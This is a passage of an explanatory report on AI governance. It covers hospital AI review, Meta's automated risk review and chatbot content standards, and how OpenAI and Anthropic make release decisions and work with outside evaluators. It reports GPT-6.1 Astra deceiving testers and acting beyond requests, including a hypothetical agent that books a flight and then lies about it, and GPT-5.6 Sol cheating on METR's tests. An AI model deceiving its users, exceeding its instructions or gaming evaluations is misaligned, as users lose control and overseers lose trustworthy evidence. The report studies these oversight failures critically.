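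In *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, Hujber reports that Michael Cary, a professor at Duke's nursing school, argues that fairness also depends on whether patients benefit equally from the decisions a model supports. There is little evidence on how to achieve this in practice. Gadhoumi and colleagues, most of whom work at Duke, reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, of ways to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. Most reported success, but none had tested its method in real clinical care.

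### Tools that write notes and messages

Hospitals also use generative AI to draft notes from recorded consultations and replies to patients' messages. These drafts are as hard to test as a bank's chatbot. A fluent note can still leave out an allergy. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to treat such tools as a source of meaningful risk, since they can invent facts, give different answers to the same question and sound certain when they should not.

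Raths's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* describes SCRIBE, a framework Duke researchers developed for evaluating note-writing software. The researchers also evaluated AI-drafted replies to patients and found that they had a good tone but were sometimes incomplete. A doctor who reads only the draft note or reply may not notice a gap, so reviewers need to compare it with the recorded consultation or the patient's message. Microsoft's reviewers of Copilot Health had a related worry about information that users leave out.

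The usual safeguard is for a clinician to check each draft, but Joyce and colleagues warn that people come to rely too much on automated output. Checking also takes time, which could cancel the tool's main benefit. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs Duke's programme, told Hujber that her team asks whether such a tool reduces work without introducing errors, and does not proceed if the answer is unclear. Many documentation tools fall outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, so a hospital's own review may be the only one they get.

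### What smaller hospitals can afford

Unlike most hospitals, Duke has a medical school with many statisticians. Parker and colleagues worked with six health systems that had AI governance programmes and interviewed others. They found that governance took a lot of resources everywhere, though they give no dollar figures. Some systems had only one to three people for it. Reviews there sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, privacy and legal compliance, checks that Epic's first sepsis model could have passed. In those cases, staff judged local performance from informal pilots or after the tool was in use.

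Besides money, a hospital may lack enough cases to measure a model's performance precisely. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a year and its model catches 30, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. Even with excellent staff, the hospital would need several years of data to match the precision Michigan could reach in a few months, and the model or the patients might have changed by then.

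Hospitals can partly solve this by pooling results. The American College of Radiology already collects data on certain AI tools from participating organisations, reports back to each one and looks for wider trends. Pooling helps to find a tool that is getting worse everywhere, but an average could hide a fault at one small hospital. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to give poorer health systems technical support, and warn of an "AI divide" without it.

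### US rules on disclosure by suppliers

Hospitals that cannot run many tests depend more on what suppliers tell them. The federal HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers of certified health record software to disclose 31 items about the predictive tools they supply, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The items include a tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. Developers had to provide this information in plain language by 31 December 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, as the National Law Review notes.

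The same federal office, ONC, has now proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements as soon as the rule became final, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review still described HTI-5 as a proposal, and the existing requirement stays in force until a final rule replaces it.

ONC wants to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. It also cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. In a letter to ONC about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label, as Montgomery had done with IBM's factsheets.

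A hospital's reviewers can use the 31 items before the hospital buys a tool, even if ONC is right that few doctors read them while treating a patient. A clear description of the data behind Epic's first model, including its reliance on billing codes, would have given reviewers a reason to test it locally or ask Epic for better evidence. Duke could still test a poorly documented model on its own patients, but a hospital with one reviewer might have only the supplier's sales material.

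## Meta: automated risk review and chatbot rules that passed internal review

Meta had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy at the end of 2023, according to its *Privacy progress update*. But they were reviewing an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month, and a later version of the update puts the average at 1,800. The reviews cover everything Meta launches, including AI products. Meta has since automated much of the work.

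### A review that began with a privacy settlement

Meta's duty to review every product comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In a 2012 settlement with the FTC, the company, then called Facebook, agreed not to mislead users about their privacy. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken this agreement, for instance by letting app developers collect data about a user's friends even when those friends had chosen stricter settings. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and to follow a new order for 20 years.

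Under the FTC's order (2019), the company must review each new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it. The review covers the risks to users' personal data, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. The company must record whether it approved the product, approved it on conditions or rejected it. If a product presents a material risk (the order gives products for minors as an example), the company must also write a longer statement that includes any known safeguards it decided not to use and the reason for each. This requirement is valuable because almost any product looks carefully designed if the file lists only the safeguards it has.

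An outside assessor evaluates the programme every two years and must cite specific evidence rather than rely primarily on what managers say. Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) reports that the assessment then under way had already taken more than 200,000 audit hours, which indicates effort but not what the auditors found.

The order protects only personal data. A chatbot that flirted with a child could comply with the order if it handled the child's data properly. Meta also reviewed products for other harms, such as danger to minors and the spread of false information, but the order does not specify how Meta should conduct those reviews.

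### From human reviewers to an instant decision

In a human privacy review, experts from several functions assessed a project and decided what had to change before launch. For example, if a team wanted to suggest friends by reading users' phone contacts, the experts might have agreed on condition that the app delete the numbers of people without an account. A technical reviewer would then have checked that the code deleted them. If the team objected, the dispute went to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

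Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Internal documents they had seen described a new process in which a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and the requirements the project must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team generally decides whether to request a human review.

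Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The 90% figure is compatible with this if nine in ten changes are minor, as many changes to an app probably are. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman of Meta told IAPP that the new process would initially cover privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He said it was for questions that did not need "nuanced discussion", and that people would handle issues the automation did not address.

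Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching more products with less scrutiny would create more harm. Meta now says that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates its engineers, which would answer part of Krieger's objection if privacy counts as much as speed.

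Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She said a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, but that people must check it. Human reviewers who handle over a thousand cases a month will also tire, disagree with one another and skim forms.

The new process may have changed who holds authority more than it changed the technology. Previously a project could not launch until a reviewer approved it, so a reviewer who was unsure could wait. Now somebody has to request a human review. Privacy teams might also lose their power to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*, which cites the news site The Information. Meta's headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union.

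### The system in 2026

In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, describes a broader system in which software also fills in documents and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. He says AI does a "first pass" in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the hardest problems. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback".

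It is unclear whether the experts check every result before launch or only a sample. If they check only a sample, most products launch on the software's decision alone. Protti says the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for problems caught, missed or wrongly flagged.

The system relies on hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting a user's data within a set time after a request. When a new AI product raises a question that no requirement covers, senior experts decide it, and their decision becomes a requirement for later products. Like IBM's use of precedents, this saves work and makes decisions more consistent, but a bad decision could spread to every similar product.

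### The chatbot content standards

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, reports that legal, public policy and engineering staff, including Meta's chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

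The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. One sample reply listed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the standards forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

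Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous" and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and said Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to release the new version.

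The worst examples do not look like slips, because the same document set a limit for children under 13, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. Some of the people who approved the 200 pages may never have read those examples. The document also said its standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" behaviour, so the approvers may have been judging what Meta could tolerate rather than what was good for a child. The published reporting does not show who objected, if anyone did, or what reasons the approvers gave.

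### Investigations and court cases

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August 2025, according to the online advertising trade publication PPC Land. Three days later, the Texas Attorney General announced a separate investigation into whether Meta's and Character.AI's chatbots misled children by posing as mental health services (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, 2025).

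Meta's spokeswoman Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate. Meta temporarily limited teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, according to The Decoder (2025). *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*, from the news aggregator Particle, reports that in early 2026 Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide while it built parental controls, but kept its general assistant available.

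In January 2026, a New Mexico court released internal documents from the state's December 2023 lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram. The documents state that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companion chatbots after safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off. Stone replied that the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic'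 AI Chatbots Online*.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). The August ruling also requires Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, according to PPC Land, although neither decision was mainly about chatbots. That requirement applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, PBS reports.

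The state had also asked for a child safety monitor. The judge refused because the monitor would have decided what to measure and how much harm was acceptable, as well as taking the measurements. Later that month, Meta accepted an independent auditor as part of a proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general. The settlement is worth up to $17 billion and needs court approval. The auditor would have wide access to information and could report concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The announced terms cover social media features such as time limits and notifications, and do not mention chatbots. Colorado's attorney general said on the same day that chatbots were "a comparable concern", according to Whitford and Miller (2026) in *AI chatbots offer next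 front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

Reviews can fail because nobody thinks of a harm, because the people in charge know about it and accept it, or because someone reports it and nobody acts. Automation affects each of these failures differently.

Unintended consequences are the hardest risks for a questionnaire to catch. Suppose a photo app will automatically make each user a cheerful video of their year. The team truthfully answers "no" to questions about whether the feature collects new data, shows it to anyone else or uses health information, and the software approves the feature. In December a woman opens the app and sees pictures of her son's funeral set to dance music. The review missed this harm because nobody writing the questionnaire had thought to include a question about grief.

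A human reviewer who had recently lost a relative might have thought of this harm, but others might not have. The weakness is the fixed list of questions, and a person who works through it will miss the same harm. Software that reads the whole proposal and lists ways it could hurt someone might do better than either the list or a human reviewer. Protti says that Meta's system scans proposals for potential issues, but doesn't say whether it looks for harms outside the existing requirements.

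Sending new risks to human reviewers only partly solves the problem, because somebody must first recognise that a risk is new. The photo team would not have asked for a human review of a risk it had not noticed. Microsoft's factual routing questions have the same limitation.

Some harms become visible only after release. Facebook's People You May Know feature suggests accounts users might want to connect with. In an internal chat from October 2020, which became evidence in a New Mexico case, an employee wrote that the feature "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". To catch this, Meta needed to measure who was contacting whom. A reviewer who checked only whether the suggestions were accurate could have missed it, since an adult looking for children to exploit may well want the accounts the feature suggests.

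Companies should also expect people to use a product in ways its designers did not intend. Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, then "expressed exasperated surprise" that users were not using its chatbots as intended.

### Harm that reviewers accepted or managers ignored

The content standards are better evidence of a harm that people foresaw and accepted. The approvers came from several functions, as many companies recommend, and they approved a rule written in plain language. More experts or a longer questionnaire would not have helped if the approvers thought the behaviour was tolerable. They needed a firm rule against sexualising children that no product team could weaken, or an independent person with the power to refuse approval.

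Automation could have made this failure worse. If Meta had turned the standards into automated requirements, software would have approved a flirtatious chatbot every time, because the rules allowed it. But software could also have compared the 200 pages with Meta's other policies, which Stone said the passages contradicted. Finding contradictions between long documents takes less work with a language model than with a committee.

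The FTC's order requires Meta to give a written reason for each safeguard it rejects when addressing risks to personal data. If Meta had also done this for child safety, a director or auditor could have seen why it launched companion chatbots without parental controls and who made that decision.

When a company fails to act on a reported harm, it already has the information it needs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers before Reuters obtained the standards, yet the rule allowing such conversations was still in them when Reuters asked about it. Safety staff had also raised repeated concerns about companion chatbots, according to Storyboard18's account of the New Mexico documents. If those concerns stopped with a manager who did nothing, the reporting channel failed and the remedy is to improve it. A better channel would not help if the concerns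 reached Zuckerberg and he accepted the risk by deciding to go ahead.

Meta's old procedure sent unresolved disputes to the chief executive, so it could not protect staff who disagreed with him. As with IBM's ethics board, much depends on who can overrule the reviewers. The FTC's order addresses this for privacy by allowing only a committee of independent directors to remove the officers responsible for the privacy programme, and by having the outside assessor meet that committee without managers present.

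### Comparing automated and human review

Meta's audits of its automated decisions could answer some of these questions, depending on what they measure. Most projects probably have no serious problem, so a high rate of agreement between the software and experts would be weak evidence, as high accuracy was for the telephone company's complaint tool.

A better test would give both the same projects, without letting either see the other's answer. A separate panel would then decide which reported problems were real. Suppose Meta did this with 1,000 projects and got these results.

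| Serious problems | Software caught | Software missed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts caught | 22 | 6 |
| Experts missed | 8 | Unknown |

The software caught 30 problems and the experts caught 28. This difference could easily be due to chance, so Meta would need a larger sample to say which was better. Using both was better than using either alone, since together they found 36.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many problems both the software and the experts missed. The software caught 22 of the 28 problems that the experts found, or 79%. If the 30 problems it found were 79% of the total, there were about 38 (30 ÷ 0.79), and both missed about two. This assumes that the software is no more likely to miss a problem when the experts miss it too. If both rely on the same list of requirements, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the number missed by both could be much higher.

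Meta would also need to follow products after launch. It could randomly assign some low-risk projects to human review and others to automated review, then compare complaints, incidents and later corrections. It should weight these outcomes by severity, because one feature that helps adults find children does more damage than many badly worded privacy notices.

It should report totals as well as rates. Suppose reviewers passed 1,200 projects a month and 2% later caused an incident, which is 24 incidents. If faster review raised the number of projects to 1,800 and reduced the rate to 1.5%, there would be 27. Each project would be safer, but users would face more incidents, as the former executive feared. (Meta's own rise from 1,200 to 1,800 reviews may partly reflect a broader definition of review.)

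Meta could also test the software by giving it the original proposal for a feature that later caused harm and checking whether it predicts that harm. Invented proposals with hidden risks would be a fairer test, because a language model may have read about the real harm during training.

The FTC's assessor is well placed to examine Meta's move to automated product review. When Meta changes a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor must judge how effective the new version is and explain why. Product review is one of these safeguards, so this rule should apply to its automation. However, the assessment goes to the FTC and covers only privacy. The auditor in the proposed settlement with the states could look at the safety of young users, but it is unclear from the announced terms whether that would include Meta's internal reviews.

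## OpenAI and Anthropic: release decisions and outside evaluators with staff-like access

OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their reviewers must consider dangers that bank validators rarely face, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or takes over much of the work of AI research. The two companies largely write their own rules for judging these dangers, whereas the FTC's order specifies what Meta's privacy reviews must cover. In late 2026, both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

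### Thresholds, reviewers and the person who decides

Each company publishes a safety framework with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, had two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for instance by helping people with little training to make a known biological weapon, while one with Critical capability could open up new routes. The framework tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

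Under that version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts the residual risk. A board committee oversees the process. Like Microsoft's vice presidents, the person who decides is also responsible for getting products out.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic periodically sets out the dangers of its models and explains why it considers those dangers acceptable. It also lets senior leaders and the board veto major advances in capability. Anthropic can rewrite the policy, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic more than they would a company under a regulator's order.

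Both companies publish a system card with each major release, a long piece of model documentation covering the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), for example, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons. The higher threshold concerns new ones.

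### A survey of 16 employees

The documents for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show how evidence leads to such a judgement. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate research and development. If it could, work on more powerful models or weapons might advance faster than anyone could prepare safeguards.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's Risk Report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. Tests of how well the model worked on its own would normally have supported the first claim, but Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of them, so they could no longer show the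 limits of its abilities. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The survey has some value, since these employees presumably know what a new researcher does. But 16 people are a small sample, and they were judging their own employer's product. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR had some information that Anthropic's decision-makers lacked in February, including impressions from months of public use.

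The judgement became harder with later models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report and the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare before the danger is serious, and the company loses that time if it recognises the crossing late.

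### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day.

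Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond a request without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). These findings came from alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend, rather than capability tests, which measure what it can do.

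Suppose a user asks an agent to look for a cheaper flight, and it books one, cancels the old ticket and reports that it only compared prices. The agent has exceeded its instructions and lied about it, but a capability test might record that it can use a booking site well. Agents that are better at working alone can do more damage before anyone notices.

This is the clearest case so far of an internal review stopping a product close to launch. OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for the following month, which is evidence that the safety staff had some influence, although the loss was probably bearable because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and still on sale. Microsoft, by comparison, publishes only the number of sensitive uses it reviews.

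Jain's explanation leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the decision. Jain does not say how often the model deceived testers, how many tests they ran, what rate of deception OpenAI would have accepted, or how GPT-6 Astra did on the same tests. If GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as badly, customers were already using a model with a similar fault.

It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain spoke for it, but under the 2025 framework the chief executive or a delegate would have decided. Deception was not one of the three areas that version tracked, so OpenAI may have applied another standard. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as for users. Cancelling the launch protected customers, but OpenAI's staff could still have been exposed if they kept using the model.

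OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The most useful comparison would be the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same alignment tests.

OpenAI gave both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. With safeguards off and nobody defending the network, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI released both models despite these very dangerous abilities but held back another that it could not trust to follow instructions. This is arguably reasonable because a company can try to block users who ask for help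 with a cyberattack, but such controls are less useful if the model itself goes beyond an innocent request.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools.

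Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can instead examine this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. It compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

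Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

METR had started work before the announcement. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on the disputed threshold.

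METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The estimate came from a combined score on many tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. Given this uncertainty, a threshold set at a particular speed would not have been decisive, even for people with access to the company's data.

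### Redactions at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction worked. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

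Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding it serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but it can also serve safety, since a faster race would leave everyone less time for testing. However, the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert might have drawn another conclusion.

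The disclosures about the redactions still helped. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the table, a reader might have assumed that there was no unpublished evidence, much as a hospital searching Copilot's audit log might have assumed that the log was complete.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had used outside testers for years before it let any of them work inside the company. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of deception, cyberattacks, planning laboratory work and other subjects. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal.

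These testers sometimes had weak rights to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the report. METR and OpenAI informally understood that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

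In November, OpenAI announced better terms with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 |
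| Scope | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Access | Like an employee's, for six people, with equipment and workspace | Embedded, within the agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions; METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Independent, with no veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |

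OpenAI's scheme involves more organisations, so one group's mistakes are less likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic's gives a single team a broader view, whereas an evaluator with a narrow scope might examine a model's tests thoroughly without learning that a manager had ignored the results. The right to request delays could also matter, because a report published two months after a release cannot influence the people deciding whether to use the model.

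Access also creates security risks. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key METR used to reach public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but companies still have a legitimate reason to restrict what outsiders can take away.

### The proposal for internal audit

Unlike embedded evaluators, who are outsiders and can publish, internal auditors would be insiders who report to the board of directors, from whom the company should keep no secrets. The December 2025 paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sets out what these auditors would examine at each of its three levels.

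Model audits would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful answers. They give the most direct evidence but need scarce experts, can delay releases and quickly go out of date. System audits would cover who can use unreleased models, how well the company protects them from theft, and whether staff respond to alarms. Governance audits would cover release decisions, board oversight, and whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework.

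A safety tester measures how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceives people. An auditor would check whether OpenAI set its standard before seeing the results, whether it applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra, and whether anyone tried to overrule the testers. The auditor's findings would also help OpenAI's directors judge the next release decision.

Governance audits are relatively cheap because auditors can rely mostly on interviews and documents, but this reliance is also their weakness. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and written procedures but had not fixed a known software flaw before its huge data breach in 2017.

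The paper favours a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The company can then restrict its most sensitive material to its own auditors. Staff moved from the safety team would bring technical knowledge, but they would need a waiting period because they might otherwise audit controls they had designed. Annual audits are the professional norm, but frontier companies change faster than that, so the paper also recommends rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event, such as a release without the required sign-off.

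The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, creates some demand for this work. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They do not have to set up an internal audit function.

Frontier developers with a function like the one in the proposal are hard to find. The paper found little evidence that assurance at these companies went beyond particular technical claims to cover governance or compliance with their own frameworks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, so, like Microsoft, it must carry out some internal audits. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have described an audit team that reviews release decisions and reports to the board.

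### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be one. Gyges's main objection is to the comparison with bank examiners. Examiners work for the government and a bank cannot opt out of their supervision, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

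Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 1,100 hours, while the outside assessment of Meta's privacy programme took over 200,000 hours. The comparison is rough, because Meta's assessor had to cover a whole programme and METR was studying one subject, but it suggests that a team of this size will never see large parts of Anthropic. METR already had money to grow when Gyges was writing. In August it had announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

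METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. Gyges considers this a form of payment, and also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Free access is less troubling than cash because METR needs it to do the tests, but losing it would still hurt METR.

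Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the issue more directly, because Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little reason to alarm them about it. Anthropic admits there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

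METR's November reports, published after Gyges's argument, are some evidence against its harshest version. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers that most of the key evidence was missing. But METR could not have stopped a release. Its main power is to embarrass the company, whereas a bank's validator can restrict a model, at least until a senior manager objects.

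Evaluators also depend on companies for the data they see. When METR investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in 2026, it initially had two days on the premises. OpenAI invited METR back twice because the earlier data had been too limited. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the investigation would have been worse if the company had refused.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a different concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can check accounts against accounting rules, whereas METR's team had to decide what would count as evidence while collecting it. If Cotra is right, experts need to see one another's evidence to develop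 better methods, which makes the redactions more harmful.

### When the model knows it is being tested

All these arrangements rely on tests that reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly such tests can fail. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden shortcuts, more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

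| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

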